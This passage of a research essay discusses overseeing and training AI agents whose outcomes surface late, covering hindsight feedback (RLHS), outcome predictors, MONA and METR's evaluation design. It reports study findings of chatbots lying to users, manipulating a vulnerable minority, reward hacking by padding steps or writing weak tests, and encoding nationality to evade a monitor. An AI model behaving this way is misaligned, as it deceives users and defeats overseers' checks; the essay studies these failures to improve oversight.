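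A short limit cuts off many good runs, so scoring them as failures creates false negatives, much as an advertising platform does when it labels clicks too soon. If the baseline is 0.5, leaving out a cut-off run in effect scores it 0.5, while counting it as a failure scores it 0. The 0.5 is closer to the truth if 60% of cut-off runs would have reached the right answer with more room, but 0 is closer if only 5% would have. The limit is only part of the explanation, since He and colleagues saw no benefit from filtering at a limit of about 3,000 tokens.

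*EasyPPO* (2026) reports a severe failure of filtering in PPO, a training method in which a critic network provides the baseline. When the researchers left cut-off runs out of the training of both the agent and the critic, the average reward of completed runs rose, but the share of runs cut off approached 100% and the overall reward stayed low. The critic had learned to predict the reward given that a run finishes, so nothing in the training directly encouraged the agent to finish.

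Suppose an agent partway through a problem can answer now, with a 40% chance of being right, or keep thinking. If it keeps thinking, it has an 80% chance of being cut off and, if it does finish, a 70% chance of being right. Continuing therefore succeeds only 0.2 × 0.7 = 14% of the time. But if the software discards cut-off runs, each one counts as the baseline. The baseline is 0.4 when the agent nearly always answers at once, so continuing appears to be worth

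0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.46

This is more than 0.4, so the agent continues more often. The few runs that finish after more thinking are usually right, so the baseline rises and continuing looks even better. Eventually, almost every run continues. The success rate rises from 40% to 70% among completed runs but falls from 40% to 14% among all runs.

*EasyPPO* tests a remedy that leaves the cut-off runs out when updating the agent but keeps them in the critic's training, so the baseline includes the failures. In the example, the share of runs that continue stops rising at about 29%, so about 23% of runs get cut off instead of 80%. The improvement in the experiments was also only partial. Training was still unstable, with a sharp rise in the share of runs cut off at one point and a drop in reward.

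Cursor chose not to filter in Composer 2's simulated training after seeing no benefit in small trials. It also made cut-offs rarer by having the agent summarize its work so far when a run gets long, then continue from the summary. The final reward applies to every part of the run, including the summaries, so training discourages summaries that lose important information. Cursor says few runs now reach the limit.

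## Overseeing AI agents whose results become known only later

Suppose an AI agent completes 1,000 software projects for different clients. A hundred of them contain a fault that surfaces after 12 months on average, with an exponential delay as in the two-ad example. Half of the clients who run into a fault switch to another supplier without reporting it. An auditor who counts the reports gets these results:

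| Months since completion | Faults that have surfaced | Faults reported | Measured fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22 | 11 | 1.1% |
| 12 | 63 | 32 | 3.2% |
| 24 | 86 | 43 | 4.3% |
| 36 | 95 | 48 | 4.8% |

The true fault rate is 10%. The measured rate rises as late faults are reported, but it never passes 5% because half of the affected clients say nothing. An auditor who knew the delays could estimate the 5% after three months by dividing the 1.1% measured so far by 22%, the share of eventually reported faults that surface in that time. To find the rest, the auditor would have to inspect a random sample of projects or track down the clients who left.

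Now suppose a second agent produces 150 faulty projects, but its faults take three years on average to surface. After three months, 12 have surfaced and clients have reported six, so its measured fault rate is 0.6%. An operator choosing between the agents then would pick the worse one, and training on three-month reports would favour faults that surface late. This is an inference from advertising systems, where short waits favour ads whose customers buy quickly. Researchers have not observed it in this form in agents.

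A developer can handle delayed results by collecting feedback once the consequences are known, predicting the result early, or rewarding each step according to where an overseer expects it to lead.

### Feedback after the consequences are known

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. People usually judge an answer immediately, so they have to guess how the advice will turn out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, point out that the answer itself influences this guess. They distinguish two ways to value an interaction:

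- The foresight value is the benefit a person expects, given what they believe after talking to the model.
- The hindsight value is the benefit expected under a separate model of the world, which the conversation can't change.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. An honest chatbot gets a rating of 3 out of 5, and the customer buys nothing. A chatbot that falsely claims one of the televisions has 8K gets a 5, because the customer expects to be happy with the television. Once it arrives without 8K, the customer would give that chatbot a 1. Training therefore favours lying over honesty unless it uses ratings given after the television arrives.

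Waiting for real purchases would be slow and would expose people to losses, so Liang and colleagues simulate the consequences. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and makes a decision. The customer rates the chatbot only after a language model has generated the outcome. The simulator can make errors, but if it doesn't read the conversation, those errors don't depend on what the chatbot claimed, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating.

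They tested this on advice about shopping, restaurants and courses. Each case had three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see all the features, but the customer had to ask about them. The customer's true utility was

- 0 for choosing nothing
- −1 for choosing an option that didn't meet the customer's requirement
- the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, for a suitable choice

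Training the shopping chatbot on immediate ratings steadily raised satisfaction but pushed true utility below zero, so customers would have done better to buy nothing. Satisfaction and true utility both rose when the chatbot was trained on hindsight ratings.

Liang and colleagues trained the chatbots with language models as customers, then recruited 200 people to shop with the finished chatbots. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

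| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at first ratings would have seen almost no difference between the two.

This is good evidence that later feedback can correct flattering or false advice, but the experiment was easier than the audit in two ways. First, the outcome was already in a table when the chatbot answered, so the simulator only had to reveal it, whereas nobody has a table of which software projects will fail next year. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex processes with many stages will need more elaborate simulations. Second, the simulation produced a rating from every customer. Judging by the departures from music services and the Pandora experiment,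 real clients with the worst outcomes may be the least likely to answer a survey a year later.

Hindsight can also omit the outcomes of choices people didn't make. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information. If a chatbot had wrongly talked someone out of a suitable product, that person would never have found out.

### Training on the users who are easiest to influence

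In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) show how badly training on immediate ratings can go wrong, and for whom. They started with a safety-trained model and repeatedly trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

In one setting, a chatbot tried to book a flight with a tool that returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and gave bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned it, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. A rating collected at the airport would expose the false claim. It would probably not reveal why the chatbot had discouraged the trip, because a user who stayed home would never learn that the tool had failed.

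In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful urge, such as taking drugs. Most users gave good ratings only to responsible advice, but a minority also gave them to encouragement. Even when this minority was 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encouraged the harmful behaviour only in them.

An average would hide this, because if those 2% of users later lowered their ratings from 5 to 1, the overall average would fall by only 0.08. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal it either, since the chatbot scored about the same as before training. An overseer would have to look specifically for the affected users, as with the people in crisis who kept using ChatGPT.

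Williams and colleagues also tried removing harmful conversations from the training data, using a second model as the judge. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and discouraged bookings instead. The chatbot receives no penalty for a removed conversation, just as Composer received none when Cursor discarded its invalid tool calls. Williams and colleagues tested keeping the harmful conversations as negative examples, but this was not clearly better than the other filters. The judge often failed to recognize the subtler behaviour and so could not penalize it.

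Later feedback isn't always better. In a third setting, users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave some of their ratings after trying it. The simulation gave them a pleasant first experience, and the chatbot learned to encourage them. Williams and colleagues call this setting unrealistic, but it illustrates the general problem that feedback given after the pleasure but before the harm rewards bad advice more than feedback given before either.

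All these users were simulated, so the results show that training can produce targeted manipulation when some users reward it, but not how many real users would reward it.

### Predicting the result of an unfinished run

If an overseer could tell from the first part of an agent run how it would end, there would be less need to wait. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, built a predictor called Precog-RM for this purpose. It works in three steps:

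1. A text encoder turns each of the agent's actions, and each response from its environment, into a list of numbers.
2. A small neural network condenses the whole sequence into a single point. Its training places successful and failed runs of the same task far apart.
3. The predictor averages the points of a few known successes and a few known failures at the task. It then predicts success or failure for a new run according to which average is closer.

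Gill and colleagues measure accuracy by AUROC, the chance that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen successful run above a randomly chosen failed one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Precog-RM scored between 0.78 and 0.95 on complete runs of new tasks, depending on the benchmark and the agent.

A version for unfinished runs makes a prediction only when it is confident enough. On a customer-service benchmark, with a confidence threshold of 90%, it stopped 45% of runs early, and 84% of its predictions for those runs were right. On a medical benchmark, it did little better than chance, though it also abstained more often.

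Such predictors can get misleadingly high scores when the evaluation compares runs of different tasks. Suppose an agent attempts an easy task and a hard one equally often, and succeeds 90% of the time on the easy task and 10% of the time on the hard one. A predictor that uses only the task's identity gets an AUROC of 0.90, although it can't distinguish a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) examines how much of the measured accuracy remains when this advantage is removed. Gill and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing runs within each task.

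The same issue may help explain a disagreement about how soon an agent's failure can be predicted. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, predict failure from an agent's internal activations after its first exchange with the environment. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested measures of an agent's uncertainty on long research tasks and found that they were of little use for predicting the result until near the end. At the last step, confidence in runs with a correct answer was 15 percentage points above its average over the first 70% of the run. In runs with a wrong answer, it was 6 points below its earlier average. The two studies used different signals and tasks, so both can be right. A prediction from the first exchange may also mainly reflect how hard the task is for the agent. Such a prediction can save computing power but doesn't help an overseer judge how the agent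 did the work.

### When the prediction becomes the reward

Gill and colleagues also used their predictions to train a small language model on customer-service tasks, with 16 attempts at each task. When the predictor was confident how an attempt would end, the software stopped the attempt and used the predicted result as the reward, which resembles bootstrapping at a time limit.

The untrained model passed 20.8% of the test tasks. The table shows ordinary training and three of the six configurations they tried:

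| Training method | Computing saved | Test tasks passed | Share of the ordinary gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 35.0% | 100% |
| Threshold 80%, a quarter of attempts always finish | 10% | 35.6% | 104% |
| Threshold 80%, any attempt can stop | 47% | 31.9% | 78% |
| Threshold 70%, any attempt can stop | 63% | 28.3% | 53% |

The differences between the first three rows are uncertain because each figure averages only three training runs, which typically varied by two to four percentage points. The last row suggests that wrong predictions eventually cause real damage.

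This was hard to see in the training rewards. Late in training, the average reward was 0.29 to 0.37 with predictions and 0.30 without them. Gill and colleagues conclude that the predicted rewards did not bias training, but the average with predictions includes the predictor's own guesses. On the test tasks, where every result was real, five of the six configurations did worse than ordinary training.

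A predicted result is a surrogate, so it has to satisfy the surrogacy condition for the new behaviour that training produces. Suppose successful coding agents usually run the tests before they finish. A predictor will learn to predict success when an agent runs the tests, and an agent trained on those predictions could learn to run the tests and ignore the failures. Always finishing a random quarter of attempts, as in the second row, protects against this because those attempts receive their real rewards. They also provide new examples for training the predictor. If any attempt can be stopped early, new examples come only from attempts whose predicted results were uncertain.

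An agent's behavior also depends on how developers combine predictions. Process reward models score each step of an agent's work, and developers usually add up the scores. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports research that identifies this summation as a main cause of reward hacking with such models. Suppose three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, for a total of 1.9. An agent can raise the total to 6.4 by adding five pointless steps that score 0.9 each, without fixing the bad one. The survey's remedy is to use the lowest future score instead of the sum, so the padded run still scores 0.2. The change substantially reduced the hacking, though an agent can still look for steps that the model overrates.

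All these predictors learned from runs whose results were available as soon as the runs ended. A predictor of faults that surface after a year would have to learn from old projects, whose records would have the same gaps as the auditor's. If it learned from the three-month reports, it would treat 89 of the 100 faulty projects as sound.

### Rewarding each step for where it should lead

An overseer can also leave the eventual result out of the reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose this for agents whose plans people can't fully understand. An ordinary reinforcement learner maximizes its cumulative reward. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains the agent to maximize only

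reward now + overseer's approval of this step

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, made without seeing what follows. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if the overseer sees the point of each step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. In the audit, it would gain nothing by delaying a fault or driving away the clients who might report one.

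They compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, each of which contained a loophole that takes more than one step to exploit:

- **Programming.** A language model writes tests for a problem and then writes code, which it has to run against its own tests. The first reward depends on whether the tests are correct, but ignores how much they cover. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that bad code could pass them.
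- **Loans.** A model summarizes an application without the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from the summary alone. In the artificial data, the right decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its tone. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor didn't notice.
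- **Boxes.** A simulated agent on a grid earns a reward for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera with one box and went on to push both into the hole.

MONA prevented the exploit in all three settings. In the first two, it used the same rewards as ordinary training, except that later rewards no longer influenced earlier steps. The programming model earned less measured reward but wrote better code according to separate, high-quality tests. In the loan setting, changing the nationality on an application did not affect the MONA-trained model's decisions.

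MONA lowers performance when the measured reward is accurate, because an agent can't learn a good plan if the overseer doesn't see why its steps are useful. The standard example is "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts took it for a mistake, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. In the box setting, training over more steps tended to improve performance but made the exploit more likely. When the overseer had poor foresight, good results required training over more steps.

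MONA also can't prevent single-step exploits. The programming model could still write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to rely on monitoring rather than MONA for the systems of the time. Reward hacking has persisted. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two closely related DeepSeek models on identical tasks, and the one trained with reinforcement learning exploited scoring flaws much more often.

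### Hindsight or foresight

RLHS and MONA give nearly opposite advice. Liang and colleagues want evaluators to see the outcome before they judge, while Farquhar and colleagues want approval to be independent of it. Farquhar and colleagues criticize RLHS directly, and one of their experiments supports the criticism. In the loan setting, they based approval on the outcome when a fixed copy of the model made the decision from the summary. The exploit came back because a summary that secretly conveyed nationality led to better outcomes.

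The disagreement is mainly about what an agent can influence. In the shopping experiment, the chatbot could change only what customers believed about a television, so once they saw the outcome, it could no longer deceive them. In MONA's settings, the agent could change how the outcome was measured, so rewarding the outcome rewarded the tampering. An agent that writes software for a client can write a reassuring report, which is an argument for hindsight, but it can also write the tests that decide whether the work passes, which is an argument for foresight.

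MONA has a corresponding weakness, because the agent still has an incentive to make each step look better than it is. Hindsight removes this kind of influence. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge the weakness and expect other methods to address it, because people can detect a single misleading step more easily than a misleading plan.

A better forecaster doesn't necessarily help. Farquhar and colleagues consider an overseer who asks a prediction market how well each step will turn out. In the loan setting, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then unknowingly approve the exploit. A forecast of the recorded result has all the flaws of the record, so the overseer has to judge whether a step is good as well as whether it will score well.

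MONA therefore depends on how well overseers can judge single steps, and recent evidence is discouraging. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked four leading AI models to find the first mistake in failed attempts at programming tasks. They then restarted the agents from different points in each attempt to see how the chance of success changed. For 66% of the answers, the chance didn't fall at the step the model named. Only 7 of 188 answers identified the decisive step. The newest models also reported mistakes in 18 of 20 successful runs.

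This casts doubt on methods that treat such labels as the truth. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) trains a predictor to treat a failing run as sound until its first serious uncorrected error. This is more sensible than marking every step of a failed run as bad, provided that the label marks the right step. MONA could still work, because its overseer can give useful approval without finding the one step that ruined a project. In the box experiments, even a noisy overseer could produce good behaviour with a suitable training horizon.

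### Evaluators have missing outcomes too

Overseers usually base their judgment on past cases with known results, but they lose some of these cases for the same reasons that operators do.

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) describes an example at METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. In early 2025, METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. It began a second experiment that August, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for.

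By then, some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made the problem worse.

Random assignment can't correct for tasks that never enter the experiment. Suppose AI halves the time for four out of ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other six. If a developer submits only those six, the measured saving is zero, although the true saving is 20%. METR's raw estimates were time savings of 18% for developers from the first study and 4% for new ones, both statistically compatible with no saving. METR thinks these estimates are probably too low. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*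 (2026) makes deliberately generous assumptions about the missing developers and tasks and arrives at a speedup of about 20%.

Using records of ordinary work avoids the refusals but requires other assumptions. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa infers that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagree. This inference depends on a line of code being as good as it used to be. If the new code had more faults that surface a year later, the count of merged lines would not reflect them.

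The refusals matter for oversight as well as for measuring productivity. One way to check an agent is to have people redo a random sample of its projects by hand, but going by METR's experience, they would be least willing to redo the projects on which the agent saves the most work.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) examines tests of forecasting ability in which a model predicts events as if from an earlier date, so that researchers can score the answers immediately. These tests can include only questions that already have an answer. If the question is whether a country will have a civil war before 2036, and the answer is known in 2025, it must be yes, because a "no" could not be confirmed until 2036. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, had resolved early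 in this way, so a model could answer them without forecasting.

The bias would be much worse in the audit. A fault can prove a project bad within three months, but nothing can prove a project good that quickly. Only the 11 projects with reported faults have known results, so a forecaster that called every project faulty would get a perfect score.

Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the time of the test. Waiting for a churn label's window to close follows the same rule. An auditor could ask whether each project develops a fault within a year and score only projects at least a year old. That removes the bias from early resolution, but projects with faults that take longer to appear or that nobody reports would still count as successes.

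If a forecaster is trained on events in random order, later events can give away the answers to earlier questions. Putting the events in date order prevents this, but then the forecaster has always already been trained on what happened just before the event in question. Paleka and colleagues warn that it learns only to predict the near future, which is of little use for judging faults that take a year to appear.

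### Clearer feedback from longer tasks

Longer tasks also have an advantage for oversight. As agents take on longer projects, people will give them fewer judgments, but each one can cover the whole result. A client can use a finished program and see whether it works, whereas a programmer who accepts one edit is judging a fragment, often before running it. The finding that an agent's confidence becomes informative only at the last step also suggests that the evidence about a run is clearest when the run is complete.

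Scoring the whole project also removes some of the incentives that short tasks create. On a short task, Composer could protect its score by asking a question instead of making a risky edit. If the client scored the finished program, a missing feature would lower the score whether or not the agent had attempted it.

An operator can compare agents using fewer projects when the true outcome of each project is known. Suppose one agent's projects are faulty 10% of the time and another's 20%. If the operator eventually learned the true state of every project, about 200 projects per agent would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five. If the operator knew only about faults that clients reported in the first three months, the observed rates would be 1.1% and 2.2%, and the same test would need about 2,100 projects per agent.

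That second figure is valid only if both agents' faults surface equally fast and clients report them equally often. If one agent's faults take three years to surface, as in the audit, a larger sample can't correct the comparison. The operator would then learn more from inspecting a few hundred randomly chosen projects thoroughly and following them for years than from early reports on a million.
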